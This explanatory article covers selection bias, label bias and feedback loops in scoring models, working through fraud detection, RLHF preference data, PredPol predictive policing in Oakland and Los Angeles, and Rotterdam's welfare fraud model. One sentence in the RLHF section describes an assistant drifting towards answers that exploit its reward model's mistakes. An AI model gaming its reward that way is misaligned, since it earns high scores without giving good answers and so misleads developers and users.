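# Selection bias and feedback loops in the human preference data used to train AI assistants

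## How official records and human ratings become training labels

Public agencies use scoring models to choose which benefit claims to investigate, which tax returns to audit and which districts to patrol. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT use a scoring model to grade draft answers during training, and the assistant learns to produce answers that earn high grades. Both kinds of scoring model learn from records of what people did. A fraud model learns from the files of past investigations, while the records used for an assistant's scoring model include the choices of people who read two answers and picked one.

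A fraud model trained on investigation records can learn the habits of investigators as well as those of fraudsters. If investigators spent years on one neighbourhood, it will be overrepresented in the records, and the model will flag it again. An assistant trained on human ratings might similarly learn patterns that reflect who was asked to give them. If so, the error could grow with each round of training or stay the same.

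### What a scoring model learns

A scoring model is trained on a table of past cases. Each row holds some facts (a claimant's age, the type of benefit, a history of late forms) and a label, which is the recorded outcome or judgement that the model learns to predict, such as "fraud found". Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible, but doesn't check whether the labels are correct. The model's score for a new claimant is roughly the share of similar past cases that had the label.

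For any group of people, the share with a "fraud found" label is a product of three quantities:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of examination × chance that the examiner records it

Both chances refer to people who did commit fraud, and the identity assumes that examiners never record fraud against an innocent person. Statisticians usually combine the last two factors into one, called the "propensity score". *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives a short proof of this version, which holds because, with no false records, every recorded fraud is a real fraud that somebody examined and wrote down.

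Two hypothetical groups each contain 10,000 people, 5% of whom commit fraud. When investigators check someone who has committed fraud, they detect it 80% of the time. They check 40% of group A, chosen at random. They check only 10% of group B, and the table shows two ways they might choose those people.

| | Group A, random checks | Group B, random checks | Group B, checks on tip-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
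| People who committed fraud | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| People examined | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudsters among them | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Frauds recorded | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Recorded rate, whole group | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Recorded rate, examined people only | 4% | 4% | 12% |

If the agency checks people at random within each group and treats everyone without a fraud record as honest, its model learns that group A is four times as risky as group B, although the two behave identically. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) sets out the general result that a model that treats "labelled" as "guilty" estimates the chance of getting a label. The comparison is still misleading after allowing for false records. If examiners wrongly record fraud against one in a hundred of the innocent people they check, group A gets 38 false records and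 group B nine or ten.

The agency could instead drop everyone it never examined. This works if it checks people at random. Both groups then come out at 4%, below the true rate of 5% because examiners miss a fifth of cases in each group. It fails if the agency relies on tip-offs. The examined-only model then rates group B three times as risky as group A, while the whole-group model still rates A as riskier. Both models are wrong, because the two groups have the same true rate.

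Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study that found speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding, as estimated from mobile phone movements. Differences in scrutiny also affect the inputs a model uses to score people. Many pretrial risk tools add up prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models such a tool for two groups that have the same true rate of the outcome but are watched unequally. The more heavily policed group accumulates more of these markers, which can produce more false alarms. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that if two people have the same arrest record, and where they live has little effect on how they behave, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, because it takes fewer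 offences there to build up that record. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher score.

### When the label is missing

In the fraud example, a case gets a label only if an investigator opens a file. Labels like these, which exist only for cases selected for examination by an earlier decision, are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they will turn up for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists areas with the same structure, including child welfare, lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

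A hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives over 15,000 calls a year about possible child maltreatment, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied models that learn from the investigated calls, using removal of the child from home within two years as the label. The county wants to know P(Y | X), the probability of that outcome Y given the facts X of the call. The model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a worker judged the call worth investigating, so it has to extrapolate for calls that any worker would dismiss.

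How much this matters depends on why the labels are missing. If the gaps depend only on facts in the data, inverse-probability weighting can correct for them by weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of being collected. If the checks in both groups are random, a record from group A counts two and a half times and a record from group B ten times, so A's 160 recorded frauds and B's 40 both count as 400.

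Weighting has two requirements that enforcement data often fail to meet. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being examined, because weighting can't make up for records that don't exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels routinely violate this condition, because the cases officials find obvious never get a label. Second, the data must capture all the reasons officials had for choosing which cases to examine. Otherwise, labels can be missing not at random, meaning that the chance a label is missing depends on the value it would have had. Tip-offs have this effect in the third column of the table, where investigators open a fraudster's file far more often than an honest claimant's, and the file doesn't show why. For decision-makers who see more than the algorithm does, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives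 only partial answers. To get exact ones, it has to assume that officials had no such hidden reasons.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the damage. De-Arteaga and colleagues built a partly simulated version of the hotline data in which every call the workers dismissed was harmless. A model trained only on the investigated calls did poorly on the dismissed ones, but testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the failure. A small random sample is a more dependable check. If the fraud agency thoroughly examined 500 people drawn at random from each group, it would expect to find about 25 fraudsters in each.

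### Three faults that go by the name of bias

"Biased data" can mean a biased sample, a label that measures the wrong thing, or a feedback loop. Fixing one may not help with the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases or people on record differ systematically from those the model will be used on. For example, suppose an agency investigates every claim in one city, gets every verdict right, trains a model once and then applies it to farming villages. The sample does not represent the villages, even though the labels are accurate and the model never influences its own training data.

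A health insurer that uses spending to find its sickest patients can misidentify them even if it has complete records for everyone, because spending measures the care that patients received, and a patient who needs care may not get it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this label bias, a systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. They prove that under some conditions, giving a model trained on biased labels more information about each person makes it better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the outcome the label stands for. Adding more records doesn't help either if they contain the same error.

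A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's output changes the data it is next trained on. Retraining on new data doesn't create a loop if cases enter the dataset regardless of what the model decided, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They also simulated a platform that started with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The second group was less interested, on average, in the one item the platform could recommend. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, only 89 of the 1,000 users were from the second group. The clicks were accurate and the starting sample was balanced, so the loop itself produced the imbalance.

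Feedback loops aren't always harmful. In another simulation by the same researchers, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and clicks on its recommendations gradually reduced the error to about zero. Runaway loops, in which the error grows with each round, are the worrying kind. The standard fear about predictive policing is that patrols create the crime records that direct the next patrols. But even a growing error can level off, as in the first simulation, where the shrinking group settled at 8.9% of users.

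### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It learns from preference data, which are records of which answer people chose or how they rated a single answer.

The process begins with a prompt and two or more candidate answers, usually written by a model. A rater then chooses between the answers. A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a hired worker, a survey participant or an ordinary user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater's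 preference for the second answer is the label.

Developers next fit the reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, r, for each answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding five points to every score would change nothing, and the scores don't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the labels are relative too, since the chosen answer is better than the alternatives on screen,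 but sometimes all of them are wrong.

In the last step the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, the assistant would drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − τ × distance from the starting model

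where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets how strict the penalty is. In theory the best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/τ) and rescales so that the total is one. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero, however much people would have liked it.

Under these formulas, the choice of raters can bias an assistant even without a feedback loop, and a looser penalty, meaning a smaller τ, enlarges that bias. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, while the affected population, meaning the people who use the assistant or bear the consequences of its answers, splits evenly. The reward model learns a lead of about 0.85 points for A, the logarithm of 70/30. If the starting model gave only these two answers, equally often, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time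 with τ = 1 and 97% of the time with τ = 0.25. If the developers had weighted their raters to match the affected population, the lead would have been zero and the assistant would have given each answer equally often at any value of τ.

The standard formula assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences, as Liu and colleagues note, so it hides differences between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling comparisons from many people "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'" and that the resulting score depends partly on how the developers sampled.

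Preference labels can also measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled view and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those flips may have occurred because removing raters changed the makeup of the group as well as the amount of noise.

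It is harder to tell from the method alone whether a loop exists, though the conditions for one are present. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps as a cycle that developers repeat, and Lambert reports that developers prefer to collect ratings on answers from their current family of models. The current assistant therefore helps determine which answers later raters can choose between. But RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and Lambert adds that outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from other AI systems.

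Four questions make the enforcement cases and the preference-data cases comparable:

1. Who or what gets a label? In enforcement it is the people and places that officials examined. In preference data it is the answers that somebody showed to a rater, and the rater's identity matters as much as the answer's.
2. What does the label record? An arrest differs from a crime, and a click or a quick choice between two answers differs from a considered judgement.
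3. What do the developers take a missing label to mean? A fraud model may count an unexamined claimant as honest. A reward model has no such default for a person nobody asked, whose views simply don't enter the calculation.
4. Does the model's output change the next labels, and if so, does the error grow, shrink or stay the same?

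## Predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland

Unlike burglary, drug possession has no victim to call the police, so police records of it depend heavily on where officers patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, fed drug records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that American police departments bought to predict where crime would happen. Their study became a standard example of a feedback loop in policing, but it was a simulation, and no Oakland officer followed its predictions.

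### Where the software would have sent police

In 2010, Oakland's drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. To check whether drug use clustered in the same way, Lum and Isaac used data that didn't come from the police, a 2011 national health survey that asks a representative sample of people about their drug use. They applied its results to a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic makeup as the real ones. The resulting map showed drug users living all over the city, roughly in line with population.

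One weakness of this comparison is that it assumes drug crime happens where users live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption on the grounds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Dealers could still cluster on particular streets, but that seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap.

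PredPol's algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely. It divides a city into squares and predicts each square's crime rate from its past incidents:

predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past incidents, of θω × exp(−ω × days since the incident)

Here μ is the square's background rate, θ sets how much each recorded incident adds, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The program uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and its founders described it as race-neutral for that reason. But an incident missing from the police database adds nothing to the sum.

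Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the three groups. This disparity comes from selection bias in the records, which carried over into the predictions. It doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the predictions never changed the records.

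Lum and Isaac then added the feedback loop. They assumed that extra officers would find extra crime, so whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased that day's recorded crimes there by 20% and fed the enlarged records back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between the flagged squares and the rest of the city grew wider than in the original run. As HRDAG points out, this result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, and the loop would distort even a representative set of records. But the 20% is an assumption, and it limits the distortion because no square could end up with more than 1.2 times the incidents that police recorded there.

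### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far a loop like this can go if nothing limits it. They reduced a city to two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A the next day. Ideally, an area with 60% of the crime would get 60% of the patrols.

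Suppose that the two areas have the same crime rate, so the correct share is 50%, but 60% of the balls are red. The officer visits A on 60% of days and finds about 60% of new crimes there, so on average the share stays at 60%. Chance moves it up or down at first, when each new ball makes more difference, and then it settles. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, in which the likelihood of a long-run share x for area A is proportional to

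x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1)

where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the share will almost certainly end up between 55% and 65%, and further patrols won't correct it. The loop preserves the error in the starting records, but on average the error doesn't grow, so this isn't a runaway loop.

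It becomes one if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. The probability that the next new ball is black is

(b × 0.11) / (a × 0.10 + b × 0.11)

where a and b are now the current numbers of red and black balls. If the two colours start equal, B gets 52.4% of new records, which happens to be its correct share of patrols (11/21). But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of the new ones. Whatever share B has, its share of new records is larger, so the process can only settle when every patrol goes to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, as long as the urn starts with at least one ball of each colour. Area A ends up with no patrols despite having almost as much crime.

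The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and it can be very slow. By the same formula, if the two areas start with equal records, B builds a two-to-one lead only after A's record has grown about a thousandfold. The drift is faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, which trains only on recent incidents.

### Oakland's numbers in the urn

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They took the two areas with the most recorded incidents, Top1 with 609 and Top2 with 379, and started the urn with one ball per incident, coloured by area. From the drug-use estimates, they put the true rates at 3.69 incidents a day in Top1 and 2.82 in Top2. The correct share of patrols for Top1 is therefore 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%.

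Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each, and it converged on sending every patrol to Top1. They report similar results when records never expire, though the formula above suggests the drift would then take much longer.

Real police databases also contain crimes that residents report, and those reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose the model gives reports and police discoveries equal weight, and Top1 currently gets a share x of the patrols. All of Top1's reports come in, but officers make discoveries there only on the days they visit, so its new records are proportional to 3.69 × (1 + x). Top2's are proportional to 2.82 × (2 − x), because it gets the remaining 1 − x of the patrols. The share stops moving when

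x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

If Top1 starts with the correct 56.7% of patrols, it produces 58.9% of the new records. If it then gets 58.9% of patrols, it produces 59.6%. The increases keep shrinking, and the share settles at 59.9%, the same limit that Ensign and colleagues' general formula gives. The error is about three percentage points instead of 43.

The researchers also compared Top1 with a randomly chosen area that had only seven recorded incidents. Top1 had 87 times as much drug crime as this area according to the records, but about 1.6 times as much according to the survey-based estimates.

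| Top1's share of patrols | Compared with Top2 | Compared with the random area |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the starting records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Long run, police discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Long run, discoveries and reports weighted equally | 59.9% | 65.9% |

Including reports therefore replaces a runaway feedback loop with a limited error, whose size depends on how much weight the reports get. When patrols are split between Top1 and Top2, the formula would send 78% of them to Top1 if reports made up a tenth of the weight, and 57% if they made up nine-tenths.

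Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's algorithm on the same areas for a simulated year, 300 times, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The results were less consistent than the urn model's, with patrol shares varying widely from run to run. The algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports from residents.

### Discarding records to correct the loop

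Ensign and colleagues fix this by discarding some of the crimes that police discover, and more of them in areas police visit more often. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls are different colours.

Suppose A and B have the same crime rate, with a 10% chance that a visit finds a crime, but 90% of patrols go to A. Over 1,000 days the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves nine from each. More generally, if A gets a share x of patrols and the true rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

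- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates, whatever the current patrol pattern. Reports from residents don't need this correction, because patrols don't affect whether they arrive. In the simulations, the repaired urn appeared to converge to the correct shares, and the repaired version of PredPol fluctuated around them.

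Inverse-probability weighting gets the same result without discarding data. A's 90 discoveries and B's ten would each count as 100. Ensign and colleagues describe their repair as a variant of this method, known in survey statistics as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works better here than in the fraud example because the software itself sets the chance of a patrol, so nobody has to guess why an official chose to look in a particular place.

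The repair has two requirements that real policing may not meet. The first is that every area must have some chance of a patrol. The simulation picks the officer's destination at random, with better odds for areas with higher predicted crime. PredPol's customers instead sent officers to the squares at the top of the list, so a square just below the cut-off might get no patrols. Agencies that select some cases at random, as tax authorities do for some audits, avoid this problem.

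The other requirement is that discoveries and reports track true crime. The repair corrects for how often police visit an area, but not for differences in what they record there. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers in A make arrests for things that officers in B ignore, and so record twice as much crime per visit. The repaired urn would settle on sending two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that there is considerable evidence of skewed crime reporting and that their solution might fail if this requirement is not met.

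### The company's reply and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's makers said they did not predict drug crime. In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal, Lum and Isaac replied that they studied drug crime because they could compare police records with a health survey, and such a comparison is harder to make for property or violent crime. They also noted that Oakland had approved $158,400 over two years for PredPol before the city's police department cancelled the contract.

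The company's reply still matters, because if a program learns mainly from burglaries that victims report, it is closer to the mixed urn than to the one that sends every patrol to the same place. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that any loop in such a system would lead police towards places where residents are asking for help. They studied arrests during a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. In the published version, they disclose that two of the three co-founded PredPol and are among its directors.

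On each day of the trial, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, had drawn up the map, and the officers didn't know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. If the algorithm had made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed about 70% of the time for whole divisions and 40% of the time inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division changed little. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, after adjusting for the number of days:

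| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues suggest that arrests rose because the algorithm was better at finding high-crime places. The last two columns fit that explanation, since arrests rose no faster than reported crime in two divisions and more slowly in Foothill. But if the patrols caused police to record more crime, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the patrols' effect.

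The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make the racial mix of arrests much worse than the analysts did. It can't show that either was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because arrests in Los Angeles might already have been biased under both. There were also so few arrests inside the boxes that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Across the three divisions, arrests there rose from 82 to 182 for Black people and from 20 to 32 for white people.

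The trial wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop either. Algorithm days and analyst days were mixed in the same divisions, so any extra records from one day's patrols could have influenced both kinds of map later. Its results also don't contradict Lum and Isaac's. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion over.

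### What PredPol predicted in practice

In 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of white residents. The median correlation with the number of predictions was 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents, so the pattern was widespread but not especially strong in a typical place.

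PredPol's predictions also included drug crime, with nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company advised customers to leave out such offences but that police agencies made their own decisions.

MacDonald said that some neighbourhoods got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup couldn't rule this out because it had no independent measure of crime comparable to the health survey Lum and Isaac used. Its analysis therefore shows that the predictions were unequally distributed, but not how much of that inequality was due to error. The Markup also describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the software would have brought Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The study identified a way to reduce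 the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company didn't adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

Unequal predictions can start a feedback loop only if officers act on them. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions. Poor record-keeping doesn't fully explain that figure, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), because Plainfield officials said they had bought PredPol but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day.

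None of these studies followed a complete loop in a real police department, from predictions to patrols to new records and back to new predictions. The Markup examined real predictions but could rarely tell what officers did with them. The Los Angeles trial covered real patrols and arrests but didn't measure their effect on later predictions. The runaway loop has appeared only in mathematical models and simulations. They show that it could happen if police rely on crimes they discover themselves and follow the software closely, but police in Plainfield, at least, did not follow it.

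### Where such systems stand in 2026

Many of PredPol's customers stopped using its software, including 11 of the 13 agencies that replied to The Markup in 2021, the year the company renamed itself Geolitica. But police still use similar tools. The police department in Worcester, Massachusetts, uses ResourceRouter, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*. SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter, states in its *ResourceRouter FAQs* that it won't model crimes that are "largely susceptible to enforcement bias". If applied strictly, that rule would exclude drug possession.

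*UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2026) describes a much larger system that Britain is building, an AI-powered map of street-level crime across England and Wales, paid for by the government's research funder. It will cover knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour. Shops and victims report many thefts, which should make the theft data less dependent on where police look. Police find some knives by searching people, so records of knife carrying could have the same problem as Oakland's drug records.

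Other systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt described an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass tips to local police, who pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. If the units used the results of those stops to improve their predictions, they would be learning from selective labels.

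## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a scoring model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Each year the city retrained the model on data that included the results of investigations it had helped select, which created in practice the feedback loop that researchers could only simulate for Oakland. Amsterdam built a similar model with much more attention to bias, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it within months.

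### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam model. The city released the model and its source code but refused to release the training data, which it later disclosed by accident in the code behind some charts. The data didn't include the labels, so the journalists could see who was in it but not which of those people had broken the rules.

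The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It ran these through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to bring in bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. The label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included honest mistakes.

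According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the training data came from 12,707 past investigations, and the model selected up to a third of the people the city investigated each year. The city chose others at random or by theme, such as single men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports says the city also used anonymous tips, although the city named only random checks, themes and the model when it described its methods.

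These routes produced a training set that did not represent the city's welfare population well. About half the people in it had a violation on record, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Yet age had by far the largest influence on the score, and younger people scored higher. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random and 21% of young recipients had broken the rules, their recorded violation rate could easily have fallen anywhere between 10% and 32% by chance.

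### Mixing tips with random checks

Suppose 21% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, have broken the rules, and investigators catch every violation they look for. They check 1,000 people from group A at random and find 210 violations. They check 1,000 people from group B because of tips, which are right half the time, and find 500. A model trained on these records would rate group B as 2.4 times as risky as group A, even though every record is accurate and the city checked the same number of people from each group.

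Rotterdam's own figures show how much the results depend on the route. The table combines numbers from Lighthouse Reports with two documents from the city, Gemeente Rotterdam. *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) is an internal report on the model's first trial, and *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN* is a set of written answers to councillors.

| How the city chose people | Period | Share with a violation |
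|---|---|---|
| At random, in the model's first trial | 2017 | about 30% |
| High scores, in the same trial | 2017 | about 40% |
| At random, according to internal documents | before the 2021 suspension | about 21% |
| Routine re-examinations, after the model's suspension | 2022 | 13.8% |
| Routine re-examinations, after the model's suspension | 2023 | 10.6% |
| Tips from residents | 2022 | 29% |
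| Tips from colleagues and other agencies | 2022 | 47% |

In 2022, a tip from a resident was about twice as likely to uncover a violation as a routine re-examination, and a tip from a colleague or another agency was more than three times as likely. If the two kinds of tip tend to concern different groups of people, a model trained on both will also learn that difference.

Every rate in the table is below 50%, so combining these routes wouldn't by itself produce a training set in which half the people had violations. Earlier investigations may have had higher success rates, or the developers may have chosen similar numbers of each label, as developers sometimes do. The definitions also varied. The 2017 trial counted a "hit" when the city ended someone's benefit or demanded money back.

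The definition of a violation also changed when Rotterdam relaxed its rules on gifts from friends and family and on adults living together. The number of penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021. A model trained on the older cases could have penalised people for things the city had since allowed.

### What the audit could test

Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing one fact at a time. To test gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, labeled everyone male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, which the journalists counted as high-risk. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk as fluent speakers. When the journalists combined several characteristics, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be high-risk as single Dutch men.

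These tests show what raised a person's score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. Checking that would require the labels, preferably for people the city had chosen at random. Some of the groups with higher scores may have broken the rules more often. The journalists also had to run the tests on the unrepresentative training data, though a synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results.

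The model was not very accurate overall. According to internal documents, it was 50% better than random selection, so if random checks find violations in 21 of 100 people, checks on 100 people selected by the model would find them in about 31. Investigations of the other 69 would find no violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the evidence for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city's project team was more positive. In the 2017 trial, the city ended the benefits of 22% of the 151 high scorers it investigated, compared with 9% of the control group, and the team estimated that wider use could save about €2 million a year.

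### Would the error have grown?

Lighthouse Reports warns that targeting marginalised groups more heavily can reinforce the biases in the data. But Rotterdam's loop differed from the runaway loop in the Oakland urn model, where a patrol that found nothing left the records unchanged. Rotterdam recorded a "no" when an investigation found nothing, and it trained its model only on people it had investigated, so checking more people from one group didn't automatically raise that group's recorded rate.

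In the example, the model first rates group B at 50% because of the tips. Suppose the tips then stop, and the city investigates 1,000 people from group B each year because of the model. Investigators find violations in 21% of them, so the recorded rate falls to 36% after one year, 31% after two and 28% after three. If tips also keep bringing in 1,000 people a year, the rate levels off at about 36%. The loop shrinks the error in both cases but can't remove it while the tips continue.

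If the model wrongly rates a group as low-risk, the error could last longer, because few of the group's members reach the top 1,000 and the city has to rely on its other routes to discover the mistake.

This reasoning assumes that investigators look equally hard at everyone. If they searched more thoroughly when the model had flagged someone, they would find more violations, which could perpetuate an overestimate. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), staff carry out every re-examination in the same way and don't know how the person was selected.

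Nobody outside the city has been able to measure which of these effects dominated. That would require knowing each person's label and how they were selected, and comparing these across successive versions of the model. The city also built its last version in 2020 and stopped using it the following year, so that version's results never trained a successor.

### Rotterdam's account and its planned replacement

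Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. That year, Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's audit office, criticized the city's use of algorithms. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had found similar biases in its own tests and had changed the variables four times before giving up. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but disputed the word "fraud". Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, described a re-examination as a periodic conversation that mostly uncovers mistakes. It maintained that the city had never used an algorithm in its separate fraud investigations, which start from tips or other specific signals. If so, it's unclear how the anonymous tips that Lighthouse Reports describes got into the training data.

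Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)* reports the criticism that the city should have trained the model on all recipients instead of only those it had re-examined. But nobody knows whether the others broke the rules. For a replacement model, the city planned to train only on people it had chosen at random for re-examination, so that earlier selection methods couldn't influence the results. It would leave out variables that correlated too strongly with protected characteristics. It would also compare the people selected with the whole welfare population. If 40% of recipients were women, for example, 40% of those selected should be too.

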